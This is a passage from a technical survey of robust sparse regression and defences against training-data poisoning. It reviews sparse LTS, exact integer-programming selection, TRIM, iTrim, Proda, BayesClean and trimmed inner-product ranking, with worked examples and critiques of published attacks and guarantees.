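Chen and colleagues show that support recovery can fail even with unlimited computing power. They consider a defender who has $n$ honest rows and $n_1$ false ones and knows $n$ and the sparsity $k$. The defender tries every choice of $n$ rows and $k$ features, fits least squares to each, and keeps the combination with the smallest squared error. This is sparse LTS with an exact limit on the number of features in place of the LASSO penalty.

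Their theorem assumes that the honest features and the noise are independent and normal. After rescaling, each feature has variance 1, each true coefficient is 1 and the noise has variance $k$, so the noise contributes as much variance to the response as all the true features together. The theorem also requires $n$ to be at least of order $k^3\log p$, though Chen and colleagues believe this condition is necessary only for their proof. Under these assumptions, the attacker can make the search return the wrong support once $n_1$ reaches about $3n/(k+1)$, which is 10% of $n$ for $k=29$.

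The attacker picks one irrelevant feature as a decoy. Every false row has 0 in all the true features and the same large number in the decoy and the response, so a coefficient of 1 on the decoy fits all the false rows exactly. A model that uses only the true features predicts 0 for these rows, so it fits them very badly.

The table compares the right features with a set that replaces one of them by the decoy, for $k=29$ and $n_1=0.1n$.

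| Features | False rows kept | Honest rows kept | Mean squared error on honest rows | Mean squared error on all kept rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 29 true ones | none | $n$ | 29 | 29 |
| 28 true ones and the decoy | $0.1n$ | $0.9n$ | 31 | 27.9 |

Replacing a true feature raises the error on honest rows by 2, because the model omits a relevant feature of variance 1 and includes an irrelevant one. But the false rows contain no noise, so each one the search keeps in place of an honest row removes that row's error from the total, and the search selects the wrong set.

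The 10% figure is approximate. If we allow for chance variation, as the proof does, the condition for $k=29$ is closer to 13%. On the other hand, the proof lets the search discard arbitrary honest rows, whereas a real search would discard those with the largest residuals. In that case, 1% false rows would be enough in a very large table, since the wrong set's error would be about 28.4.

The decoy values in the proof are easy to spot, because with 10,000 honest rows and $k=29$ they are about 539 standard deviations from the mean. But a cap on feature values would not necessarily prevent the attack. Suppose 10% of the $n$ rows are false, and the decoy and the response are both 4 in each of them. With either set of features, the fit keeps the false rows and drops the tenth of the honest rows with the largest residuals. This reduces the mean squared error on the remaining honest rows to about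 62% of what it was. The error is then about 17.9 with the right features and 17.4 with the decoy. A filter for unusual variance might still catch the attack, because the false rows raise the decoy's mean square from 1 to about 2.4.

The attack relies on heavy noise. If the noise had variance 1 instead of 29, the same 10% of false rows would not make the decoy worth choosing. The attack also damages little besides the selection. In the example, the prediction error on clean rows rises only from 29 to 31, and the coefficient error is about 1.4, compared with a length of 5.4 for the true coefficient vector.

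Chen and colleagues propose ranking features by trimmed inner products instead, which tolerates more false rows when $k$ is large enough.

### The original simulations

Alfons and colleagues tested sparse LTS, set to trim 25% of rows, on three kinds of synthetic data with 10% false rows. In one test the false rows had wrong responses only, with errors centred on 20. In another, all their feature values were also wrong and centred on 50. They compared sparse LTS with methods including LASSO with absolute loss (LAD-LASSO) and robust least angle regression (RLARS), which adds features in order of a correlation measure that outliers hardly affect. The table gives the root mean squared prediction error on clean data for 100 rows and 1,000 features, five of them relevant. A model with the true coefficients would have an error of 0.50.

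| Method | No false rows | False responses | False responses and features | True features missed in the last case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASSO | 0.62 | 2.56 | 2.53 | 71% |
| LAD-LASSO | 0.66 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1% |
| RLARS | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 9% |
| Sparse LTS | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0% |

Sparse LTS predicted best in both contaminated cases and selected all five relevant features. But it also selected about 2% of the 995 irrelevant features, or roughly 20, so it did not recover the true support.

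Trimming reduces accuracy when there is no attack. With 20,000 features, 100 rows and no false data, sparse LTS had an error of 2.88, twice LASSO's 1.43, and missed 16% of the true features. With false responses and features, LASSO's error rose to 5.57, while sparse LTS had an error of 2.57.

These false rows were random and were not adapted to the defence. In a fourth, more hostile test, the false rows formed a tight cluster and followed a relationship that contradicted the true one. Alfons and colleagues varied the strength of this false relationship. With 1,000 features, sparse LTS did almost as well as the true coefficients at low strengths, became much worse at an intermediate one, and recovered at higher ones. An attacker who could test different strengths would choose the intermediate one, but even there sparse LTS had a lower error than LASSO.

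They also used the cancer-cell data to predict the level of the protein keratin 18. Sparse LTS selected 33 genes and LASSO 52, with only three in common. One of these was KRT8, whose protein normally pairs with keratin 18. Sparse LTS flagged 13 of the 59 rows as outliers, but nobody knows whether those rows were wrong. Its prediction error was 0.72, compared with 1.06 for LASSO, but the error measure left out the worst quarter of each method's predictions, which favours a method that ignores a quarter of the rows.

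### Error bounds for local minima

Yang and colleagues limit how far the estimated coefficients can be from the true ones, which the breakdown theorem does not do. They study a general family of trimmed estimators, with sparse LTS as the main example. Their results apply to any point where the coefficients are a local minimum for the chosen rows and the chosen rows are the best for those coefficients. The refitting algorithm stops at such points, so the results don't require finding the global minimum.

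For sparse LTS, suppose there are $b$ false rows and more than $b$ honest ones, and that $h$ equals the number of honest rows. Under conditions on the honest features, the noise and the penalty, the coefficient error is with high probability at most

$$c'\,\sqrt{\frac{\log p}{h}}\,\left(\sqrt{k}+c''\sqrt{b}\right),$$

where $c''$ is less than 1. With 900 honest rows, 100 false ones, 1,000 features and $k=5$, the relevant features contribute about 0.20 and the false rows about 0.88, before the constants. More data with the same share of false rows shrinks the first figure but not the second.

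A separate version covers false features, but $c'$ then depends on how large the false feature values are and how far the false responses lie from what the true coefficients predict. An attacker who can enter any value can therefore make the bound as weak as desired. The slope of -0.99 in the five-point example is a local minimum of this kind, so no useful bound could cover it. The breakdown theorem doesn't need the limits on values that this theorem does, but it gives little information about accuracy by comparison, and neither theorem guarantees the right support.

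Yang and colleagues also make the computation faster. Their algorithm takes a single gradient step between choices of rows instead of solving a full LASSO problem each time. Under some conditions, the chosen rows stop changing after finitely many steps, and the algorithm then fits an ordinary LASSO to those rows. In logistic regression simulations that changed only the responses, flipping up to 10% of the labels, the algorithm took about as long as untrimmed LASSO and had smaller coefficient errors.

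### Choosing rows and features exactly

Integer programming can find the true minimum and prove that it has done so. Insolia, Kenney and colleagues (2020), in *Simultaneous Feature Selection and Outlier Detection with Optimality Guarantees*, give every feature and every row a variable that is 0 or 1. At most $k_p$ features may have nonzero coefficients, and at most $k_n$ rows may have an error term of their own:

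$$\min_{\beta,\phi}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left(y_i-x_i^\top\beta-\phi_i\right)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\beta\rVert_0\le k_p,\;\;\lVert\phi\rVert_0\le k_n ,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_0$ counts the nonzero entries. This resembles the error-term method that is equivalent to Huber loss, but it limits the number of errors instead of penalising their size. An error term can therefore absorb a row's whole residual, which has the same effect as dropping the row. Insolia and colleagues prove that the problem is equivalent to trimming $k_n$ rows, and give its breakdown point as $(k_n+1)/n$, the same as for sparse LTS with $h=n-k_n$.

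The solver uses branch and bound. It fixes one of the variables at 0 or 1 and lets the undecided ones take fractional values, which makes the problem easier and gives a lower bound on the error. If this bound is above the error of the best solution so far, the solver can discard every combination that includes that choice. When the best solution's error equals the lowest remaining bound, that solution is optimal.

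Insolia and colleagues also prove that if $k_p$ and $k_n$ equal the true numbers of features and false rows, the method finds exactly the right ones with probability tending to one, provided that the truth is far enough from every rival set of features and false rows. The separation is the mean squared gap between the responses under the truth and under the rival, divided by the number of true features and false rows that the rival misses. It must exceed $36\,\sigma^2\max(\log p,\log n)/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance.

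This does not contradict Chen and colleagues, because the separation in their attack is far too small for the theorem to apply. In the example with $k=29$ and 10% false rows, the separation is about $18/n$, and the theorem requires more than $1{,}000/n$. The theorem also assumes that false rows have the same random noise as honest ones, plus a shift. The false rows in their attack have no noise, which is why the search favours them.

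In simulations by Insolia and colleagues, exact selection removed most of the irrelevant features that sparse LTS kept. They corrupted 10% of the rows by shifting the responses and relevant features by 10, and gave every method the true number of corrupted rows. The model had five nonzero coefficients, including the intercept.

| Rows | Features | Irrelevant features selected by sparse LTS | Irrelevant features selected by the exact method | True features missed by sparse LTS | True features missed by the exact method |
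|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 53% | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| 150 | 50 | 68% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 50 | 200 | 16% | 0% | 8% | 11% |
| 150 | 200 | 41% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

With only 50 rows, the exact method missed more of the true features. With 150 rows and 200 features, it recovered the support almost perfectly but took at least 50 times as long as sparse LTS.

Insolia and colleagues also looked for gut bacteria that predict weight gain in infants, using 189 samples and 74 types of bacteria. Sparse LTS selected nearly every type and the exact method only one, yet the exact method predicted slightly better. *Robust subset selection* (2020) similarly chooses rows and features together, and its method also came closer to the true set of features than robust methods that shrink coefficients. The method guarantees only that the objective value stays bounded under a chosen amount of contamination, not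 that the selected features are right.

Recent progress has mostly been in choosing which rows to keep. Meng, Gómez and Mazumder (2026), in *Computation of Least Trimmed Squares*, report that earlier integer-programming methods could handle only about 100 rows and 10 features. They study a version with a ridge penalty in which each dropped row adds a fixed amount $\mu$ to the objective. It is then optimal to drop a row when half its squared residual exceeds $\mu$, so the coefficients alone determine which rows to keep.

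With $\mu=2$, for example, a row stays if its residual is between -2 and 2. In the five-point example with the false row (20,-20), the row (-2,-2) stays for slopes from 0 to 2, and the false row stays for slopes from -1.1 to -0.9. The rows (1,1) and (-1,-1) stay for slopes from -1 to 3, and (0,0) always stays. These limits divide the possible slopes into seven intervals, and the set of rows that stay doesn't change within an interval. A solver therefore has to consider at most seven of the 32 possible sets of rows.

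Meng and colleagues use this geometry in a branch-and-bound solver. For a fixed number of features $p$, the number of cases grows at most in proportion to $n^{p+1}$ instead of $2^n$. On synthetic tables with 5,000 rows and 20 features, their solver came within 1% of a proven optimum in one minute. No competing method did so in an hour. *Coordinate Optimality Reformulation for Mixed-Integer Convex Programs with Indicators* (2026) extends such guarantees to other losses, including the logistic loss used in classification.

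The exponent $p+1$ makes the guarantee useless for a table with thousands of features, and Meng and colleagues' solver does not select features. For tables of that size, analysts still depend on approximate methods such as sparse LTS. *Fast algorithm for sparse least trimmed squares via trimmed-regularized reformulation* (2024) offers a faster algorithm for sparse LTS.

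## TRIM tested on drug-dose, loan and house-price data

Jagielski and colleagues built TRIM, a defence against deliberate poisoning, from the refitting step that TORRENT and sparse LTS share. They tested it on three real datasets, using attacks they had designed for regression.

The health dataset covers 5,700 patients who take the blood thinner warfarin. The response is the weekly dose, and the features include genes, other medicines and demographic details. The loan dataset comes from the lending site Lending Club, and its response is the interest rate. The house dataset gives the sale prices of 1,460 houses. After the researchers turned every category into a feature of 0s and 1s, the health, loan and house datasets had 167, 89 and 275 features. They scaled all features and responses to lie between 0 and 1, took 1,400 rows from each dataset and trained on a third of them, or about 467,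 which is fewer than two rows per feature for the house data. The contamination fraction ranged from 4% to 20%.

### What made the attack stronger

Jagielski and colleagues' baseline is the PDF attack of Xiao and colleagues, adapted to regression. It copies random training rows, replaces each response $y$ with $1-y$, and adjusts the features by gradient steps to raise the learner's penalised loss on the clean training rows. Jagielski and colleagues varied three parts of this attack. The starting response could be $1-y$ or that value rounded to 0 or 1. The gradient steps could change the features alone or the response as well. The attacker could try to raise either the loss on the clean training rows or the squared error on separate validation rows.

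Every poisoned row starts with a false response, so even attacks that optimise only the features corrupt the features and response jointly. The table gives the mean squared error of LASSO on the house-price data.

| Starting response | Attacker optimises | Attacker's objective | Error at 12% | Error at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1-y$ (baseline) | features | training loss | 0.034 | 0.054 |
| $1-y$ | features and response | training loss | 0.040 | 0.052 |
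| rounded | features | training loss | 0.080 | 0.172 |
| rounded | features and response | training loss | 0.080 | 0.172 |
| $1-y$ | features and response | validation error | 0.369 | 0.369 |

An error of 0.369 is very large on this scale, because guessing 0.5 for every house would give an error of at most 0.25.

At 20%, optimising the responses did not by itself increase the error, which went from 0.054 to 0.052. The error rose sharply when the attacker also switched to the validation objective. The researchers report no attack on house prices that combined this objective with optimising features alone, so we can't tell how much of the increase depended on optimising the responses too.

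The paper doesn't explain why the attacker's objective matters so much. One likely reason is overfitting. With so few rows per feature, a poisoned model can still fit the clean training rows fairly well while predicting new houses badly, and an attacker who looks only at the training rows will miss that damage.

The effect of rounding is easier to explain. For least squares, Jagielski and colleagues consider an attacker who wants to move the model's predictions as far as possible from those of the clean model. The derivative of this objective with respect to a false response $y_c$ is

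$$\frac{2}{n}\big(f(x_c)-f_0(x_c)\big),$$

where $f$ is the poisoned model and $f_0$ the clean one. If the false row has already pulled the prediction at $x_c$ upwards, the attacker should raise $y_c$ further. The response therefore keeps moving in one direction until it reaches 0 or 1. Rounding puts it there at once, which would explain why optimising the response made no difference to the attacks that started from rounded values.

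The gains were much smaller on the loan data. At 20% poisoning, the baseline reached an error of 0.027 and the best attack reached 0.038. A linear model fits these data poorly even without an attack, and the researchers suggest that false rows do less harm when the clean rows are already widely scattered.

They also devised a much faster attack, StatP, that needs no gradients. It draws rows from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of the training data, rounds every feature to 0 or 1, and gives each row whichever extreme response lies further from the model's prediction. StatP was usually weaker than the best gradient attack, but it did 11% more damage with LASSO on the loan data and beat the gradient attacks by 40% with ridge on the PDF malware data. In another test, with LASSO on house prices, false rows designed using substitute data did 78% more damage than rows designed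 using the actual training data. An attacker with more information should never do worse, so the gradient attacks used to test TRIM must sometimes have fallen well short of the greatest possible damage.

### The effect on warfarin doses

Jagielski and colleagues compared the doses the model recommended before and after an attack with 20% false rows to show how such errors could affect patients.

| Share of patients | Dose changed by at least, ridge | Dose changed by at least, LASSO |
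|---|---|---|
| 90% | 32% | 37% |
| 75% | 88% | 93% |
| 50% | 151% | 139% |
| 25% | 274% | 224% |
| 10% | 460% | 359% |

The median dose before the attack was 30 mg a week. An increase of 139% would raise it to about 72 mg. Even with 8% false rows, half of the patients had their dose changed by 75% or more. (The paper's text describes some of these figures as averages, but its table lists quantiles.)

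A hospital would probably notice a model that more than doubled the dose for half its patients. The attacker wanted to do as much damage as possible and had no reason to avoid detection.

### How TRIM works

The defender has to tell TRIM the number $n$ of clean rows among the $N$ training rows. TRIM first fits the model to $n$ rows picked at random, then repeatedly refits it to the $n$ rows with the smallest residuals until the loss stops falling. In practice this took a few dozen rounds at most.

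With the LASSO penalty, TRIM has the same objective as sparse LTS with $h=n$. Sparse LTS starts its search from 500 small samples, whereas TRIM starts from a single sample of $n$ rows. If 20% of all rows are false, about 93 of the 467 rows in TRIM's first sample will be false.

In the five-point example with the false row (20,-20), a random start can lead TRIM to the wrong slope. TRIM starts with four of the five rows, picked at random. Only one of the five possible choices leaves out the false row, and TRIM then finds the correct slope of 1. The other four choices all lead to a slope of -0.99. The limits that Jagielski and colleagues place on false values rule out such an extreme row, and a single random start was enough in their experiments.

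### A bound on part of the clean data

Let $a$ be the ratio of false rows to clean ones, and suppose that $a<1$. Write $D$ for the clean rows, $\hat\beta_0$ for the coefficients that the learner would find on them, and $\hat\beta$ for the global optimum of TRIM's objective on the poisoned data. Jagielski and colleagues prove that some set $D_1$ of $(1-a)n$ clean rows satisfies

$$\mathrm{MSE}(D_1,\hat\beta)\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-a}\,L(D,\hat\beta_0),$$

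where $L$ is the mean squared error plus the penalty. The proof takes three steps:

1. The $n$ clean rows are one of the sets that TRIM could keep. The optimum must do at least as well, so its loss on the rows it keeps is at most $L(D,\hat\beta_0)$.
2. At most $an$ of the rows it keeps are false, so at least $(1-a)n$ are clean.
3. The squared errors on those clean rows add up to no more than the total for all the kept rows. Averaging over $(1-a)n$ rows instead of $n$ raises the bound by a factor of $1/(1-a)$.

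The researchers quote a factor of 1.25, which is for $a=0.2$, or 20 false rows for every 100 clean ones. That is a contamination fraction of 16.7%. At the 20% contamination used in the experiments, $a$ is 0.25 and the factor is 1.33.

The theorem does not assume anything about how the attacker chose the false rows or how the clean data are distributed, which is unusual for such a result. It does assume that TRIM finds the global optimum. In the five-point example, the clean rows fit perfectly, so the theorem guarantees zero error on three of them. When TRIM instead stops at the slope of -0.99, its error on the three clean rows it kept is about 2.6.

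A more serious limitation is that the bound covers only part of the clean data. Suppose there is a single feature, perhaps one that marks a rare gene. It is 0 in 80 of 100 clean rows, where the response is near 0, and 1 in the other 20, where the response is near 1. Each response is off by 0.1, half of them upwards and half downwards. The attacker adds 20 rows in which the feature is 1 and the response is exactly 0. TRIM has to keep 100 of the 120 rows:

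| Coefficient | Rows kept | Error on the rows kept | Error on all clean rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the 100 clean ones | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0 | 80 clean and 20 false | 0.008 | 0.210 |

The optimum is the coefficient of 0, because the false rows contain no noise. The theorem holds, since the error on the 80 clean rows that TRIM keeps is 0.01, below the bound of 0.0125. But the error on the other 20 clean rows is about 1, so the error on all the clean data is 21 times what it should be.

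Jagielski and colleagues argue that if $a$ is small, the error on $D_1$ will be close to the error on all the clean rows, whichever rows $D_1$ contains. That would be reasonable if the missing rows were a random sample, but here the attacker has decided which rows TRIM drops, and they are the ones that carry the information about the gene. The theorem also offers no protection for feature selection, since the bound still holds in this example even though the only relevant feature has lost its coefficient.

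### TRIM and three older defences

Jagielski and colleagues compared TRIM with Huber regression and two methods that remove suspicious rows. RANSAC (random sample consensus) fits a model to a random sample of rows and counts how many of the others lie far from it. If there are too many, it rejects the model and tries another sample. Rejection on negative impact, or RONI, comes from work on spam filters. It trains the model with and without a given row and discards the row if including it makes predictions clearly worse on a small validation sample, which may itself contain false rows. (A fourth rival, based on trimmed inner products, did so badly that they left it out of their graphs.)

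With ridge regression on house prices, the attack multiplied the error by 60. Huber regression's error was 3.28 times that of the undefended model, and RONI's was 18% above it. RANSAC helped, but its error was still 4.66 times that of the clean model. TRIM's error was at most 1% above the clean model's for ridge and LASSO on all three datasets. For LASSO on house prices it was 6.4% lower, possibly because TRIM also removed some unusual houses. TRIM was also the fastest of these defences, taking 0.02 seconds on the house data, compared with almost 16 seconds for RONI.

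RONI failed because it judges each row separately, and removing one false row out of more than a hundred changes very little. The researchers say the other defences failed because robust statistics looks for outliers, and their false rows resemble the clean ones. This explanation is incomplete, because TRIM also looks for outliers, in the sense of rows with large residuals. If TRIM removed the false rows, they must have had large residuals once the model was roughly right. Huber loss is known to be weak against rows whose features and responses are both false, which may explain its result.

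The comparison also favoured TRIM because the researchers gave it the exact number of false rows. RANSAC used the same number to decide when to accept a model, but Huber regression does not use it. The researchers designed the attack against an undefended model, so the 1% figure does not show how well TRIM would work against an attacker who knew about the defence. They also did not report which features LASSO selected after trimming.

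### Guessing how many rows are false

Defenders seldom know the fraction of false rows, so they have to give TRIM an estimate. To measure how much a wrong estimate matters, Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, poisoned the same three datasets with 4% false rows and ran TRIM with assumed fractions from 0% to 10%. Error on new data was lowest when the assumed fraction was correct. A lower estimate left false rows in the training data, and a higher one removed clean rows that the model needed.

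Müller and colleagues use the training loss to choose the assumed fraction of poisoned rows, because cross-validation on poisoned data can't determine it. As the assumed fraction rises, the loss on the remaining rows drops steeply while TRIM is still removing poisoned rows, then hardly changes. Their method, iTrim, runs TRIM for a series of increasing fractions and stops at the first one that lowers the loss by less than a threshold, which they set at 0.001. If the fractions are 0%, 2%, 4% and 6%, and the true one is 4%, the loss drops sharply up to 4% and barely changes from 4% to 6%. iTrim then chooses 6%, so it removes slightly too many rows.

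Tests of iTrim covered 26 datasets and seven kinds of regression, with up to 10% false rows. For plain TRIM, the assumed share of false rows was set to 14%, as a cautious defender might set it. iTrim did better throughout, especially with few or no false rows.

The tests used an attack called Flip, which takes real rows whose responses are close to one end of the allowed range and moves those responses to the other end, leaving the features unchanged. Flip was not designed against either defence, and the attacker needs some similar data but no knowledge of the model. On the warfarin data, Müller and colleagues added 2% false rows, roughly the share that each of the dataset's 59 contributors supplied on average. LASSO's mean absolute error rose from 8.49 to 11.20, and the number of patients whose predicted dose was within 20% of the right one fell by 22%. iTrim brought the error back to 8.49.

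Even without trimming, the error of Huber regression rose only from 8.40 to 8.46, as expected when only the responses are false. The Flip attack makes the residuals as large as it can, which produces the sharp bend in the training loss that iTrim relies on. An attacker who chose more moderate responses would make the bend less sharp, and iTrim might then stop too early.

Unlike StatP, Flip also works on nonlinear models. When StatP's rows made up 10% of the training data, a neural network's error rose only from 0.051 to 0.055. Müller and colleagues explain that StatP puts its false rows in corners of the feature space with hardly any real data, so a flexible model can fit both the real and the false rows.

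### A different attack and many random starts

Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*, changed both the attack and the defence. Their attack, Nopt, maximises

$$\left|\frac{L(D\cup D_p)}{L(D)}-\frac{N}{n}\right| ,$$

where $D_p$ is the set of false rows and $L$ is now a sum over rows, not an average. If the false rows were distributed like the clean ones, the loss would grow in proportion to the number of rows and the difference would be zero. The earlier attack counted the loss on clean rows only, while Nopt counts the false rows as well.

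In experiments with 20% false rows, Nopt produced a larger error than the earlier attack for all four kinds of regression on all four datasets. For LASSO on house prices, the error was 0.10 with Nopt and 0.085 with the earlier attack. But Jagielski and colleagues had reached 0.369 on the same data with the best version of their attack, so the comparison may have used a weak version of it. Nopt's objective is also questionable, because a false row far from the fitted line adds to the total loss even if it does not move the line, which does not help the attacker.

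Their defence, Proda, deals with TRIM's dependence on a single start. It draws many small groups of rows, fits a model to each, keeps the $n$ rows closest to each model, refits, and returns the set with the smallest error. This is close to what sparse LTS does. Wen and colleagues choose the number of groups $m$ so that at least one is almost certain to be clean. If the contamination fraction is $\varepsilon$ and each group has $g$ rows, they require

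$$\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^g\big)^m\le 10^{-5}.$$

With 20% false rows, groups of six require 38 draws, and groups of 50 require about 807,000. According to the paper, a group also needs at least one more row than there are features. The full house-price dataset has 275 features, so it would require more than $10^{27}$ draws. The defences were tested on only three to eight features per dataset, which avoided the problem.

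Proda's advantage is that the defender knows in advance how long it will take, whereas TRIM could in theory go through an extremely large number of subsets. In the tests, TRIM took about 0.02 seconds on average, while Proda with groups of 50 would have taken more than 13 minutes by the researchers' own estimate.

TRIM and Proda both withstood Nopt, an attack that was not designed against either. Like TRIM, Proda requires the defender to assume what fraction of the data is poisoned. For LASSO on house prices with 20% poisoned rows, Proda's error was 0.005 when the defender assumed 20% and 0.075 when the defender assumed 10%. The model trained on clean data had an error of 0.03.

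Wen and colleagues conclude that a high guess only adds computing time. This contradicts Müller and colleagues' finding, probably because the two groups measured different things. On a bike-sharing dataset, Proda's reported error is around $10^{-19}$, compared with 0.015 for the clean model. No defence could predict new responses that much better than a model trained on clean data, so Proda's figure is probably the error on the rows it kept. That error tends to fall as the defender discards more rows, whether or not the model improves.

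### When the features have low rank

A year before TRIM, three of its inventors used the same loop as part of a larger defence. *Robust Linear Regression Against Training Data Poisoning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2017) assumes that the clean feature matrix has low rank, apart from some noise, so a small number $k$ of underlying directions accounts for nearly all the variation in the features. The defence first finds those directions, then runs a trimmed regression on the $k$ coordinates along them.

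Finding the directions also requires trimming, because the attacker can add rows that point in other directions. The defence looks for the $n$ rows that a rank-$k$ matrix approximates best. For features without noise, Liu and colleagues prove that this method recovers the right subspace if, for every subspace with fewer than $k$ dimensions, the clean rows outside it outnumber the false rows. They also prove that if this condition fails, there is an attack against which no method succeeds more than half the time.

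The gene example fails this test. Since $k=1$, the smaller subspace is the single point 0. Only 20 clean rows lie outside it, and there are 20 false rows. A few clean rows may carry all the information about one direction, which is the weakness that this condition identifies and the theorem about TRIM leaves out.

For the regression step, Liu and colleagues bound the mean squared gap between the predictions of the estimated and the true coefficients by

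$$4\sigma^2\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{1}{1-a}}\right)^2$$

times a factor that depends on how certain the defender wants to be. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. At $a=0.2$ the expression is about $18\sigma^2$. This is looser than the factor of 1.25 for TRIM, but it concerns predictions in general and not just the rows that the defence kept. It seems to need clean rows that are well spread in every direction, since false rows could otherwise win as they do in the gene example. Like TRIM's theorem, it applies to an exhaustive search that nobody could run on real data. The practical version uses the loop from a random start.

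The researchers tested the search for directions with an attack designed to be as hard as possible for their own method. On 400 rows with $k=10$ and no noise, the method found every false row when there were 190 or fewer. The regression tests were easier because they used the general attack of Xiao and colleagues. One of these tests involved recognising malicious web domains from 91 features of a company's network traffic. Ridge regression lost accuracy quickly once about 22% of the data was false, while the new defence stayed almost perfect until the share passed 55%. No defence can survive a determined attacker who controls most of the rows, so this result mainly shows that the attack was not designed to defeat the new defence.

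The method isn't suited to feature selection because each underlying direction usually mixes many features, so the final model gives nearly every feature a nonzero coefficient. *Defending Regression Learners Against Poisoning Attacks* (2020) drops the low-rank assumption and uses local intrinsic dimensionality, which measures how much of an outlier each row is.

### False rows within the normal scatter

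All these trimming methods expect false rows to have larger residuals than clean ones. The attack that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues published in 2026 removes that difference. The attacker maximises a weighted combination of damage and concealment, where the risk of detection depends on the false row's residual $r$ under the clean model. For a single row, leaving out the penalty, it is proportional to

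$$\left(r^2-\sigma^2\right)^2 ,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the clean residuals. The risk is zero when the false row lies exactly as far from the clean line as a typical honest row does. If all the false rows lie on the same side of the line, they pull it towards them without any of them looking odd. TRIM still has to discard its quota of rows, and it may take them from the clean rows on the opposite side, which moves the line further. In one of the researchers' illustrations, TRIM removed several clean rows and no false ones, and ended up further from the truth than an undefended model.

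The attack was designed against an undefended ridge regression, without reference to TRIM or any other defence. On four datasets, including the loan data, TRIM and Proda generally did well when there were few false rows and worse as the number grew. When the attacker put most of the weight on concealment, most defences made predictions worse than no defence would have, though these attacks also do less damage to an undefended model.

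TRIM can miss false rows when there are many of them, even if the defender knows exactly how many there are. In a synthetic example, this began at a contamination fraction of about 24%. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues believe that by this point the false rows have pulled the model so close to themselves that the clean rows have larger residuals.

BayesClean, their replacement, still removed the false rows at 30% in the same example. When false rows disagree with the clean ones, BayesClean estimates more noise and accepts rows within a wider band around the predictions, so it is less likely to throw away clean rows when the model has shifted. On the real datasets, it did about as well as the other defences when there were few false rows, and better than most of them above 20% to 30%. Another defence, DUTI, also did well except on Boston house prices, but it needs a small set of trusted rows.

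The attacker in these tests did not know about BayesClean either. An attacker who did could place false rows just inside the band, and a wider band would leave more room for them.

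## Ranking features by trimmed inner products

Chen and colleagues showed that one false row can defeat convex methods and that exhaustive search can pick the wrong features. They then proposed robust matching pursuit, a method for joint corruption. For each feature separately, it discards the most extreme products of that feature with the response, so it never has to decide which rows are false.

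### Scoring one feature at a time

The inner product of a feature with the response is the sum of $x_{ij}y_i$ over all rows. If the features are independent and each has mean 0 and variance 1, this sum divided by the number of rows is close to the true coefficient $\beta^*_j$, because the contributions of the other features roughly cancel. Matching pursuit, an older method for clean data, picks the feature with the largest inner product, subtracts what that feature explains from the response, and repeats. One false row can make it pick the wrong feature, since a single huge product can outweigh all the others.

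The robust version needs two numbers from the analyst, the sparsity $k$ and an upper limit $n_1$ on the number of false rows:

1. For each feature, multiply its value in every row by that row's response.
2. Drop the $n_1$ products that are largest in absolute size.
3. Add up the rest. This sum is the trimmed inner product.
4. Keep the $k$ features whose sums are largest in absolute size, and use those sums, suitably scaled, as the coefficients.

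In the five-point example, the products on clean data are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, which sum to 10. The false row (20,-20) changes the last product to -400 and the sum to -394. Dropping the product with the largest absolute value brings the sum back to 6. Trimming one product from the clean data also gives 6, because it removes a genuine 4.

Chen and colleagues look at one feature at a time because a false row with thousands of features need not look unusual. In so many dimensions, random variation already puts every honest row far from the others. For a single feature, the method has to check only two numbers per row, the feature value and the response. The method also takes little computation, and the one-row theorem does not apply to it because it doesn't minimise a convex loss.

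The limit $n_1$ doesn't have to be exact, although setting it cautiously discards more uncorrupted products. If the analyst sets $k$ too high, the selected features are still guaranteed to include all the true ones. Chen and colleagues suggest choosing both numbers by cross-validation, but the held-out rows may be corrupted too.

### Why a surviving false product does limited harm

An attacker can get a false product past the trimming by keeping it small. The proof shows that this also limits the damage:

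1. Suppose $m$ false products survive. The method drops $n_1$ products, and there are at most $n_1$ false ones, so at least $m$ of the dropped products are genuine.
2. Every surviving product is no larger in absolute size than any dropped one. The $m$ false survivors therefore add up to no more than the genuine products that the method dropped.
3. Let $M$ be the largest genuine product in absolute size. Losing genuine products changes the sum by at most $n_1M$, and keeping false ones changes it by at most another $n_1M$.

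The trimmed sum is therefore within $2n_1M$ of the sum over the honest rows. In a very small table, an error of that size can be serious. If the false row in the five-point example is (2,-1.9), its product is -3.8, so the method drops the genuine 4 instead and the sum becomes -1.8. The honest rows add up to 6 and $2n_1M$ is 8, so the bound holds, but the feature has the wrong sign. Least squares would have given a slope of 0.22, which has the correct sign.

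With many rows, $M$ is small compared with the total. Chen and colleagues assume that the honest features and the noise are independent and sub-Gaussian, which means that extreme values are about as rare as in a normal distribution. The largest feature value is then of order $\sqrt{\log p}$, and the largest response is of order $\sqrt{\log p}\,\sqrt{\lVert\beta^*\rVert_2^2+\sigma^2}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. Dividing by $n$, the number of honest rows, shows that the attacker can shift a feature's score by at most a constant times

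$$\frac{n_1\log p}{n}\sqrt{\lVert\beta^*\rVert_2^2+\sigma^2}.$$

The ranking is right if this shift, together with ordinary chance variation, is less than half of the smallest nonzero coefficient. When all $k$ nonzero coefficients have the same size, the method therefore recovers the support with high probability as long as

$$n_1\;\lesssim\;\frac{n}{\log p\,\sqrt{k\left(1+\sigma^2/\lVert\beta^*\rVert_2^2\right)}},$$

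where $\lesssim$ means "at most a constant times". The number of honest rows must also be at least of order $k\log p$. The factor $\sqrt k$ arises because the other true features contribute to the response, and in the score of any one feature their contributions act as noise.

The theorem states this limit in terms of $k$ even for unequal coefficients, but its proof uses the ratio of $\lVert\beta^*\rVert_2^2$ to the smallest squared nonzero coefficient. That ratio equals $k$ only if the nonzero coefficients are all the same size, and a single weak feature can raise it enough to lower the tolerance considerably.

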